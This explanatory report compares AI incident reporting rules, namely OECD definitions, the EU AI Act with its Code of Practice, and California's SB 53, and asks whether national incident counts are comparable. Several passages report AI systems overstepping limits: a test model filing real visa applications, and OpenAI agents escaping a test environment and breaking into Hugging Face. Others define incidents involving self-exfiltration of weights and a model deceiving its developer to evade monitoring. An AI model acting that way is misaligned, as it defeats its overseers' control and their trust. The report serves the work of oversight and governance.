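# How national AI incident reporting rules differ in definitions and deadlines, and whether their counts can be compared

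## What an AI incident report is and what a reporting rule must settle

An AI incident report is an account of an event in which an artificial intelligence system caused harm or could have caused it. Under most of the new reporting laws, the company that built the system writes the report and sends it to a public authority. Researchers, journalists and the public also file reports, mostly with independent databases. Aviation and medicine have had reporting systems for decades, while duties aimed at AI date from the 2020s. The European Union, California and China have rules that reach AI companies, but the rules differ on what a company must report and how soon. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which rated 24 countries on public information up to August 2026, found relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in fewer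 than 30% of them.

Once authorities receive reports, they can publish totals, which readers will compare. Suppose one government counts 40 AI incidents in a year and another counts 400. The second country may have had ten times as much harm. Or its law may cover milder events or more kinds of system, its authority may look harder for incidents, or its companies may be more afraid of the penalty for not reporting. The two counts are comparable only if the difference between them reflects what happened rather than how each country defined, found or reported incidents.

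The two main public databases of AI incidents give very different counts, although both draw on press coverage. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, put the AI Incident Database at 547 incidents in September 2023 and the AIAAIC Repository at more than 1,100 entries in July 2023. The repository also lists "controversies", and the two projects classify harm differently. The 547 incidents were covered by 2,813 reports, so counting reports instead would give a figure about five times as high. Dixon and Frase head one of their lessons "Inconsistent data creates meaningless data", but in explaining it they write only that uneven reporting might not be adequate for statistics.

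### The OECD's definitions

Efforts to build a common vocabulary usually start from the work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD compared more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws before setting out its definitions in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024).

An *AI incident*, in this vocabulary, is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm must be of one of four kinds:

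- (a) injury or harm to people's health
- (b) disruption of critical infrastructure
- (c) violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that safeguard basic rights, workers' rights or intellectual property
- (d) damage to property, to communities or to the environment

A *serious AI incident* requires more severe harm of each kind: a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. An *AI hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. A *near miss* is an event that could have led to an AI incident, serious or not, but did not. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards, not as a separate category.

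Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an AI system to read prescriptions and print labels. After an update, the system sometimes drops a decimal point, so 2.5 milligrams becomes 25. The fault is an AI hazard from the day of the update, even before it affects a prescription. If the system prints a tenfold dose of a heart drug and the pharmacist notices in time, the event is a near miss. If a patient takes the tablets and feels dizzy for a day, it is an AI incident. If a patient dies, it is a serious incident.

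The definitions cover more than this example. Harm to mental health counts as harm to health, damage to a person's reputation as a breach of rights, and a firm's financial loss as harm to property. The definitions also cover misuse, deliberate or not, and harm during development, such as when a developer infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary information.

The OECD's definitions also leave open the hardest decision, which is how bad an incident must be to count as "serious". Two countries can therefore adopt the same terms and still count different things. Perset and Aranda write that the threshold depends heavily on context and that each jurisdiction may define it differently. Harm that puts a patient in hospital for two nights could be a serious incident in one country and an ordinary one in another. The type of harm can also differ. Election interference counts as disruption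 of critical infrastructure in countries that class elections that way, and as harm to "communities" elsewhere. *Name it to tame it*, on the OECD's website, presents this latitude as deliberate, so that regulators have shared reference points but each country chooses which incidents and hazards to address. The OECD's vocabulary has spread on that basis, and the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, defines an AI incident in nearly the same words.

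The definitions also don't specify what counts as one incident. Suppose the same fault leads to 40 wrong labels that the pharmacists catch over a year, while two patients fall ill and a third dies because of it. Since an incident may be a "series of events", one official could record a single incident. Another could record three, one for each patient, and an official who includes near misses could record 43. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists when an incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure counts once or many times, among the field's unsolved questions.

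### What every rule has to settle

A legislator who wants to turn such a vocabulary into a reporting duty has to decide who must report, which systems are covered, what kinds of events count, how severe they must be, who receives the report, how soon it is due, what it must contain, and what the authority publishes afterwards. Each of these choices can change the published incident count.

Whoever has to report an incident must first know about it. In EU terms, the pharmacy chain is the deployer, the party that uses the system professionally, and the firm that sells the software is the provider. A duty on the provider alone produces no reports if the pharmacists never tell the provider what went wrong. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a European Commission poll which found that, of consumers who had trouble with a product,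 81% told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency.

A reporting rule must also define the kinds of event it covers. Wei and Heim separate safety incidents, in which a system harms people, property or the environment, from rights incidents, which violate a person's legal or human rights, and from security incidents, in which an outsider exploits a weakness in the system. In October 2026, three American agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, made a similar distinction in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the current administration's term for advanced AI.) The document treats the AI system as the source of a "control incident" and a computer system or its information as the target of a cybersecurity incident. A control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant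 uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, and it does not require an outside victim.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an episode that shows how far the agencies' definition of a control incident departs from one that starts from harm. A model that Anthropic was testing could not load a practice copy of a government form, found the real one on a State Department website, and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. The episode fits the agencies' definition well, but it is much harder to find any of the OECD's four harms in it. Usage varies even within one agency, since NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) puts attacks on AI systems and harms from their misuse or malfunction under the single heading "SI incidents".

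A reporting rule must also set a severity threshold, the level of harm or risk that an event must reach before anyone has to report it. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim review, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none. A rule limited to major harm would therefore have covered fewer than one in a hundred of those incidents. AI failures may not follow the same proportions, but if the choice of threshold changed counts by even a tenth as much, its effect would be larger than most real differences between countries.

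Small exemptions matter too. Some American states excused companies from notifying the authorities of a data breach if the stolen data was encrypted. Kesari (2023), whose work Wei and Heim discuss, found that companies did not report such breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

A deadline has two parts, a length of time and a starting event, such as when the company becomes aware of the incident. A rule must also settle what a report contains. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published Dixon and Frase's paper, followed it in 2025 with a standard set of components for a report, including the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, and who suffered the harm. Finally, a rule must settle what the authority publishes, because readers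 who see only a national total depend on this completely. An authority can receive hundreds of reports and publish none of them, or publish a total without the categories needed to interpret it.

Wei and Heim offer a more systematic way to describe these choices. They studied reporting systems in nine American industries, from nuclear power and aviation to pesticides and healthcare, and derived seven dimensions on which any such system takes a position:

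- the policy goal, which is either learning about safety or accountability for harm
- the actors who submit and receive reports
- the type of incident: safety, rights or security
- the level of risk materialisation, meaning how far the event had progressed from a hazard, through a hazardous situation and a near miss, to actual harm
- enforcement, which makes reporting voluntary or mandatory
- the anonymity of the reporter, whose name may be open, confidential or unknown even to the recipient
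- the action after a report, such as sharing it, disclosing it, an audit or a penalty

The framework concerns institutions, so it does not cover deadlines or the layout of the form. Its additions to the eight matters above mostly concern incentives: why the system exists, whether the law compels anyone to use it, and what happens to those who do. Proposals for AI reporting tend to omit these points. Of 30 academic and policy papers that Wei and Heim coded, only three addressed all seven dimensions, and 18 did not say whether reporting would be mandatory. Legislation also has gaps. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which excludes the United States and China, found only three provisions that state both a reporting period and a consequence for failing to report. Two of them originate in the EU.

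### Why the purpose changes the definition

Sidhu and colleagues attribute much of the variation between reporting forms to a lack of consensus about what reports are for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) names three uses: limiting further harm, finding weaknesses in existing controls, and informing corrections. Public accountability is a fourth, and it is difficult to write one definition that suits all four.

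Officials who have to stop harm that is still spreading need a report before anyone has confirmed the cause or measured the damage. For emergency response, the definition should therefore include events that have not yet hurt anyone, and the first report can be a few lines long. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has urged the UK government to set up a process for learning about new kinds of AI harm before the press reports them. One of its examples is the detected use of AI in developing biological weapons. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) uses national security as its criterion and classes frontier AI development as "security-critical", along with civilian nuclear power and aviation. A wrong label in a pharmacy would not come close to meeting that criterion. Wei and Heim exclude emergency systems from their study because,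 they argue, such systems need a sharply different design.

A reporting rule meant to get faulty products corrected should define an incident by the fault. If software drops a decimal point and patients take the wrong dose, the regulator wants to know which version is at fault, and one report is enough however many patients were affected. The European Commission's draft form accordingly asks for the product's number in an EU database, its serial or batch number and its software version, as Sidhu and colleagues note. Such a definition is poorly suited to a criminal's misuse of a system that works as designed, though the misuse may do more damage than a fault.

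The 40 labels that the pharmacists caught are more useful for learning across an industry than the one that killed someone, because they show where the safeguards work and how often the system's errors reach them. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. A rule meant for learning should therefore define incidents broadly and give reporters little to fear. The American aviation regulator handed its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which has no power to punish airlines, and the system has collected more than two million reports since 1975. The design does not work everywhere, since a similar scheme for railways, also under NASA, attracted only 23 of some 800 companies. In such a system, a high count may simply mean that people trust it.

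A rule meant to hold companies accountable, by contrast, needs to focus on actual harm, name the company, and set a threshold precise enough to hold up in a dispute. When the American road safety regulator did not make clear which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, they denied that the defects existed or that they concerned safety. One carmaker later recalled cars for the problem at issue. Clear duties with consequences can work. Kesari found that mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by about a tenth.

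Wei and Heim observe that few reporting systems aim for both accountability and learning, since the threat of a fine discourages the candour that learning requires. Hoefer makes the same point about AI. A frank report of what failed and what the engineers knew helps to prevent the next incident, but it is just as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor. A country that built its law for accountability would therefore probably receive fewer but more serious reports than one that built its law for learning, even if the same systems failed at the same rate in both.

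### The rules in December 2026

The existing rules come from different branches of law. The EU's belong to its AI Act, while China's main reporting measures cover cybersecurity incidents in general. *AI incident reporting*, which reviewed the draft measures, interpreted them as an attempt to consolidate scattered duties and prepare for advanced AI. Two older Chinese rules, included in the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), concern illegal content from generative AI and deepfake services. In the United States, the White House said in October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and assigned an official to design the process. In the EU, a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems (National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July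 2026). It also redirected some providers' reports from national authorities to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models.

| Rules | Legal status, December 2026 | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | In force; duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028 | National market surveillance authorities; the AI Office for some providers |
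| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk), with the voluntary Code of Practice | Applies since August 2025 | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) |
| New York, RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
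| NIST, NSA and CISA key practices | Voluntary guidance of October 2026 | NIST, NSA and CISA |
| China, national cybersecurity incident reporting measures | In force since November 2025 | Offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China; sector regulators and police for critical infrastructure |
| China, generative AI measures and deep synthesis provisions | In force since 2023 | Cyberspace Administration of China and other competent authorities |

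## The European Union's "serious incident"

The EU's AI Act does not require companies to report every AI incident, only "serious incidents". Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of four outcomes:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- (b) a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
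- (c) a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

The Digital Omnibus left this definition unchanged, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The definition is close to the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, but it omits harm to communities and does not require a breach of rights to be serious. It also excludes hazards and near misses, so in the pharmacy chain example nobody would have to report the 40 wrong labels that the pharmacists caught.

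The Act does not define "incident" or say when a disruption is serious. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted broad criticism from industry that such vague terms make it hard to build a reporting process. Article 73, which contains the main reporting duty, required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission released a draft eight weeks late (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins, another law firm, expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but no final version appears to have come out by December 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page written by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, after the Omnibus, still lists the guidance as a draft. The thresholds that follow may therefore change, and even a final version would not bind the EU's courts.

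### How bad the harm must be

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* draws on medical device guidance to define serious harm to health. Such harm includes a life-threatening illness or injury, an impairment of a body function, a hospital stay, and treatment needed to prevent a life-threatening condition or an impairment. Psychological illness counts if it keeps a person from significant daily activities. The threshold is fairly low, since two nights in hospital would meet it. Even the pharmacy patient who felt dizzy for a day might qualify, because the draft includes temporary impairments and does not say how long they must last.

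The threshold for critical infrastructure is much higher because a disruption must be both serious and irreversible. It can be serious if it threatens lives, destroys key infrastructure or disrupts social and economic activity, and most large outages do at least one of these. The European Commission's examples of irreversible disruption include damage that requires rebuilding, contaminated water or soil, essential records that nobody can restore, a substation that would take years to replace, and the loss of a satellite. Suppose an AI system that helps to run an electricity grid fails and four million people lose power for two days. If engineers restore the grid and find no lasting damage, the outage does not meet this part of the definition, although a death during the outage might make it a serious incident on other grounds. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, does not require irreversibility.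 It covers incidents that caused or could have caused severe operational disruption, so the same grid failure could appear in one EU count and not in another.

Because these reports are due within two days, a provider may not know in time whether a disruption is irreversible. The Commission wants an initial report in that case. Some reports will therefore turn out not to describe serious incidents, and anyone who publishes a total should state whether it still includes them.

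For breaches of fundamental rights, the draft is much narrower than the Act. Read literally, the Act covers a single unlawful decision about one person if a fault in an AI system led to it. The European Commission would require a report only for breaches that significantly interfere with rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale". It argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action, and that the duty applies only to serious incidents. The second argument is circular, because Article 3(49) makes a breach of rights a serious incident however minor the breach. A court could reject the narrower reading. The draft also gives no number for a large scale, so two national authorities could apply it in good faith and receive very different numbers of reports.

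Under the draft, damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The amount of money is not decisive, but the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. This rule can include trivial losses and leave out very large ones. Destroying a €400 bicycle meets the 5% threshold, which is €20, while €4 million of damage to a ship that cost €100 million falls short of the €5 million required. A footnote adds that the harm's monetary value should generally matter, which is hard to reconcile with the rest. The draft discusses only damage to things, so it is unclear whether a purely financial loss counts, as it does for the OECD.

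The Commission sets no numerical threshold for environmental harm and refers instead to existing EU directives. The relevant factors include the prior state of the environment, how far the damage extends, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible.

### What "directly or indirectly" covers

An event is a serious incident only if something went wrong with the AI system and led to harm. The European Commission describes a malfunction as a system failing to perform as intended or to meet the performance its provider stated in the technical documentation. Its examples of incidents and malfunctions include misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour.

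The draft uses a but-for test of causation, under which a fault caused the harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. A human decision between the fault and the harm does not break the causal link. If an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly led to the patient's injury. The same is true if a bank refuses a loan because a scoring system wrongly flagged the applicant as unreliable.

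This test is broad but hard to apply. A hospital would have to judge whether the doctor would have found the tumour without the system's advice, and two hospitals could reasonably disagree. Article 73 helps a little by requiring a provider to report once a causal link is reasonably likely, without waiting for proof.

The draft also limits the test to a system's intended purpose and misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, and excludes harm from unexpected use or unexpected user errors. A fraud that used an AI system in a way nobody anticipated would therefore be an AI incident under the OECD's definition, but probably not a serious incident in the EU.

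### Which systems Article 73 covers

Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, which form two groups. The first covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, exam scoring, credit scoring and the operation of water or electricity supply. The second broadly covers AI systems that are products under the laws listed in Annex I, or safety components of such products. A chatbot for general conversation normally belongs to neither group, so Article 73 would not require a report if one contributed to a user's death, though the separate duty for general-purpose models might.

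The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider, or take over the provider's duties if it cannot reach the provider. This should reduce the number of failures that providers never hear about. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, so it will have the data for an EU-wide total.

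Since the Omnibus, some reports go to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The AI Office supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, according to a Council of the European Union working paper. In its summary of Article 73, the European Commission says providers report to the AI Office when that office is responsible for enforcement. A company that builds a credit-scoring tool on its own model therefore reports to the AI Office, but it reports to a national authority if it builds the tool on another company's model. A total published by a single member state could therefore miss incidents that happened there.

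The exemptions affect the counts even more. If the provider of an Annex III system has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law, it reports only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act. Among such laws, the European Commission mentions NIS2, a directive on the resilience of critical services, and the financial sector's rules on digital resilience. In one of its examples, an AI system decides where to cut the power when supply is short. The operator reports a serious disruption under the other laws. The AI Act requires a report if the system uses a stand-in for household income and keeps cutting off poor areas.

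Medical devices have a similar exemption. If the pharmacy chain's software counted as a medical device and a patient died of a tenfold dose, the death would be reported to the medical device authorities and would not appear among AI Act reports. If the software were neither a regulated product nor intended for a use listed in Annex III, Article 73 would not apply.

Article 73 does not cover some products, including cars, aircraft, ships and trains, which have their own safety laws. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, moved machinery into this group. The Commission must add equivalent requirements, including a version of Article 73, to the machinery rules by August 2028.

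| Type of high-risk system | What the provider reports under Article 73 |
|---|---|
| Annex III use, no equivalent duty elsewhere (such as most hiring tools) | All four kinds of harm |
| Annex III use, with an equivalent duty under another EU law | Breaches of fundamental rights only |
| Medical devices and their safety components | Breaches of fundamental rights only |
| Lifts, toys and similar products | All four kinds of harm, possibly in addition to a report under product law |
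| Cars, aircraft, ships, trains and machinery | Nothing |

The draft seems to apply the exemption for equivalent duties more widely than the Act does. Under Article 73(9), the exemption applies only if the provider itself has an equivalent reporting duty. NIS2 covers entities such as water companies, but may not cover the firm that sold a water company its AI software. Yet the Commission concludes that, for AI systems in critical infrastructure, only breaches of rights are reportable. The draft also explains earlier when a provider should treat a customer's NIS2 incident as a serious incident under the AI Act, which would serve little purpose if the provider did not have to report it. If the Commission keeps the wider reading, the infrastructure part of the definition will rarely lead to a report under Article 73.

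Because these rules divide incident reporting between different EU laws, Article 73 reports will probably contain a high proportion of discrimination cases and few deaths. A low death count would therefore not mean that AI systems in Europe seldom kill people.

The Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component", which helps determine which products are high-risk. Under the new wording, a component has a safety function only if its provider intended it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A feature that exists purely for convenience or efficiency has no safety function, but it may still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone. Fewer high-risk systems would mean fewer reports, even if the number of accidents stayed the same.

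### The duty for general-purpose models

Article 55(1)(c) creates a separate duty for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most capable models. These providers must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The duty applies whether or not anyone has used the model in a high-risk system.

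Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only for AI systems, which leaves a legal gap for models, the components from which companies build systems. The Commission relies on its own guidelines and the 2025 Code of Practice to fill this gap. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the details in Commitment 9, which covers the same four kinds of harm as the Act and specifies that harm to health may be mental or physical. It adds serious cybersecurity breaches. Reporting deadlines run from two to 15 days, depending on the type of incident.

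The addition includes cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run a copy. The Code defines exfiltration as access to the weights, or their transfer out of secure storage, by an unauthorised person or by the model itself. Stealing the weights is reportable under the Code even if it has not yet injured anyone or damaged any property, but it would be difficult to fit into Article 3(49). A company that had not signed the Code could argue that it had nothing to report, though it would also have to contend with the Commission's guidelines. The Code's glossary does not define how bad a breach must be to count as serious.

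Samwald and colleagues specify nine pieces of information that a provider must give to the best of its knowledge:

1. when the incident began and ended
2. the harm, and the victims or affected group
3. the chain of events that led to it
4. the model involved
5. the material available on the model's involvement
6. what the provider has done or plans to do
7. what it recommends that the authorities do
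8. the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any failure of safeguards
9. related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses

The initial report contains the first seven. The root cause and the wider patterns can follow in later reports, and a final report must cover everything, so one incident can produce several reports. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that one would expect the Commission's template to have a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Without one, an official counting forms could easily count the same incident three times.

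Signatories must consider near misses when they assess the risks of their own models, but under Commitment 9 they report them to the AI Office only as background to a serious incident. A signatory that had 500 near misses in a year and no serious incident would file no incident reports.

Providers also have to look for incidents. The Code's measures include reviewing police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and telling users and other companies how to report problems. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies somewhat more willing to file one. But the Code does not promise immunity, and the AI Office, which receives the report, is part of the Commission, which can fine the company.

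### Testing before release

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they go on the market or into service. Testing in real-world conditions remains covered. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that exist solely for scientific research and development. The OECD's definition has no such exclusion.

The exemption is easy to apply if a model misbehaves in a closed laboratory and the effects stay there, but harder if an unreleased model harms someone outside during an internal test. One could argue that the exemption covers the test and all its consequences, or that the test became one in real-world conditions when it reached other people's computers. The definitions in Osborne Clarke's text don't settle this. They tie "placing on the market" and "putting into service" to the EU, so a model that an American company uses only in its own American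 offices may meet neither definition.

Signatories of the Code commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which Samwald and colleagues describe as including development before release. But the Code is voluntary and exists to help companies show that they comply with the Act, so it can't extend the Act to activities that Article 2(8) excludes. The issue arose in a real case in 2026, when Bastians and Herbosch argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an OpenAI incident from July was reportable but that future incidents might not be.

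### What applies in December 2026

The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents, including how many there had been and where the EU was affected.

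The starting date for Article 73 is less clear. The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so the general starting date of 2 August 2026 still applies to it. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* accordingly lists the duty as applying to certain regulated products since that date, but Latvijas Banka gives the 2027 and 2028 dates.

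The Council of the European Union resolved this in its working paper by noting that Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. Until it applies, no system is legally high-risk. Duties elsewhere in the Act may formally apply, but nobody is yet subject to them. This is the most convincing reading because it explains how Article 73 can be in force without requiring anyone to report. If a country published its Article 73 total for 2026, it should therefore show zero or a few voluntary reports, however many incidents had occurred there.

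The totals will be hard to interpret even after 2027. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new rules start. Under the Omnibus, whether a system was already on the market depends on when the first unit of that model went on sale, so a provider can keep selling units without new obligations as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Reports would increase for several years as new systems replaced exempt ones, even if AI systems became no more dangerous.

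### A hiring tool that rejects applicants by ethnicity

Suppose a software firm sells a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants. The tool gives low scores to people whose names are common in one ethnic minority. Two hundred employers use it and interview only the applicants it ranks highest. Nobody is physically injured and nothing is damaged.

The tool is high-risk because Annex III covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. If the firm promised a ranking by qualifications, the tool has also malfunctioned. The Commission illustrates indirect harm with almost the same case, in which a recruiter makes the final choice, but only among applicants the tool has let through. A rejected applicant does not have to show that she would have got the job, because the Act requires a breach of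 obligations that protect rights, and excluding her for her ethnicity is already a breach. The causal link would be weaker if employers read every CV and treated the score as one opinion among several.

It is less certain how widespread a breach must be to require a report. The Commission's examples of reportable breaches include a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender, and such a system would surely qualify if 200 employers used it. If only one bakery with 12 applicants used it, the Act's wording would still require a report, but the draft's "large scale" test probably would not.

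The firm can't rely on an exemption either, because the exemptions for equivalent reporting duties and for medical devices still require breaches of fundamental rights to be reported. This part of the definition therefore applies wherever Article 73 does. If the firm built its tool on another company's general-purpose model with systemic risk, that company might also have to report. One discriminatory tool could then lead to two reports, one to a national authority and one to the AI Office.

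Discrimination by a hiring system is hard to detect because a rejected applicant sees only her own rejection and the employer sees only a shortlist. Someone has to compare the scores of different groups before there is an incident to report, so a country whose employers or equality bodies make these comparisons will record more of these incidents than one where nobody does.

In December 2026, the firm does not yet have to report any of this under Article 73. The duty begins in December 2027 and covers tools that first go on sale from then on. If the firm already sells the tool to private employers and does not significantly change its design, the duty may never apply.

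## California's "critical safety incident" and other American rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers large-scale disasters and failures to control the most powerful models. It has no category for breaches of rights, so California law would not require anyone to report the discriminatory hiring tool, however many applicants it rejected. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047.

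Under SB 53, developers report "critical safety incidents" to Cal OES, the state's emergency services office. The text of the law, which appears in a public database as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

- (1) unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their unauthorised modification or exfiltration, if death or bodily injury results
- (2) harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises
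- (3) loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- (4) a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

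- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts with no meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes model output that people could find in much the same form in a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model caused in combination with other software, unless the model contributed materially. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in share value does not count as damage to it, so an AI failure whose only effect was to cut a company's market value by $5 billion would not legally be a catastrophe.

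### What has to happen before a company must report

The first three kinds of incident require that someone has already been harmed. If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer does not have to report the theft until it leads to an injury or death. The developer may never learn of that harm, because the stolen copy runs on other people's computers.

The threshold for harm is much lower for bodily injury than for property damage. The injury does not have to be serious, so a developer would have to report a loss of control that broke one person's finger. If the same model destroyed $900 million worth of data and hurt nobody, the loss-of-control category would not apply, and the damage would fall below the $1 billion threshold. The EU's draft guidance, by contrast, would treat the loss of a €400 bicycle as serious harm to property if a high-risk system caused it.

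It is also unclear how much harm a "materialised" catastrophic risk must cause. Suppose a model gives expert help with a chemical weapon, and the attack kills three people when it could have killed 300. One could argue that the risk materialises only if there are mass casualties, or that the risk was real and the three deaths resulted from it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, appear to take the first reading, since they say this category requires harm of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion.

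Only the deception category can apply before any harm has occurred. To qualify, the model must have deceived its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows a catastrophe has become materially more likely. SB 53 defines neither "deceptive techniques" nor "loss of control".

Arnold and Llerena applied these conditions to a July 2026 breach in which OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but might equally have used every available means to solve their task without hiding anything. The test was meant to measure hacking skill rather than deception, so it probably did not excuse the behaviour. The increase in catastrophic risk was hardest to establish, because the breach injured nobody and cost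 relatively little. Fischer and Presta (2026) concluded in *AI Goes Off Script* that, as of late November, no escape by an AI agent had clearly met the definition.

### How the legislature narrowed the bill

The definition was much wider in the version of 8 July 2025, two months before the bill passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described that version in an analysis for its July hearing.

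| | Bill of 8 July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights, or their theft | Reportable without any harm | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | Death, injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside a test designed to elicit it | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
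| Casualties in a catastrophe | More than 100 people | More than 50 people |
| Source of the catastrophe | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | One incident |
| Role of the model in a cyberattack | Conducts it or assists in it | Conducts it without meaningful human oversight |
| Models covered | All foundation models of a covered developer | Only models trained with more than 10^26 operations |

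The lower casualty threshold widened the law, but nearly every other change narrowed it. The change to cyberattacks may be as important as the better-known change to theft of model weights, because people directed many of the attacks that involved AI in 2025 and 2026. If a criminal gang used a model as an assistant and caused $2 billion in damage, the July bill would have covered the attack, but the enacted law might not, because the gang supervised the model.

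On 5 September, a week before the Assembly voted, legislators added a condition that weight theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes physical harm, according to the local news outlet SF Public Press. The bill had changed so much on the Assembly floor that the committee held another hearing on 11 September. It heard two witnesses from each side for two minutes each, according to a transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The Assembly passed the bill the next day by 57 votes to 7.

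In its second analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) said in general terms that the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. It listed the new harm conditions, a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and the removal of mandatory independent audits. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, still opposed the bill. Nobody has publicly explained the harm condition itself. When SF Public Press asked who had made the individual edits and why, staff for Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said they could not answer.

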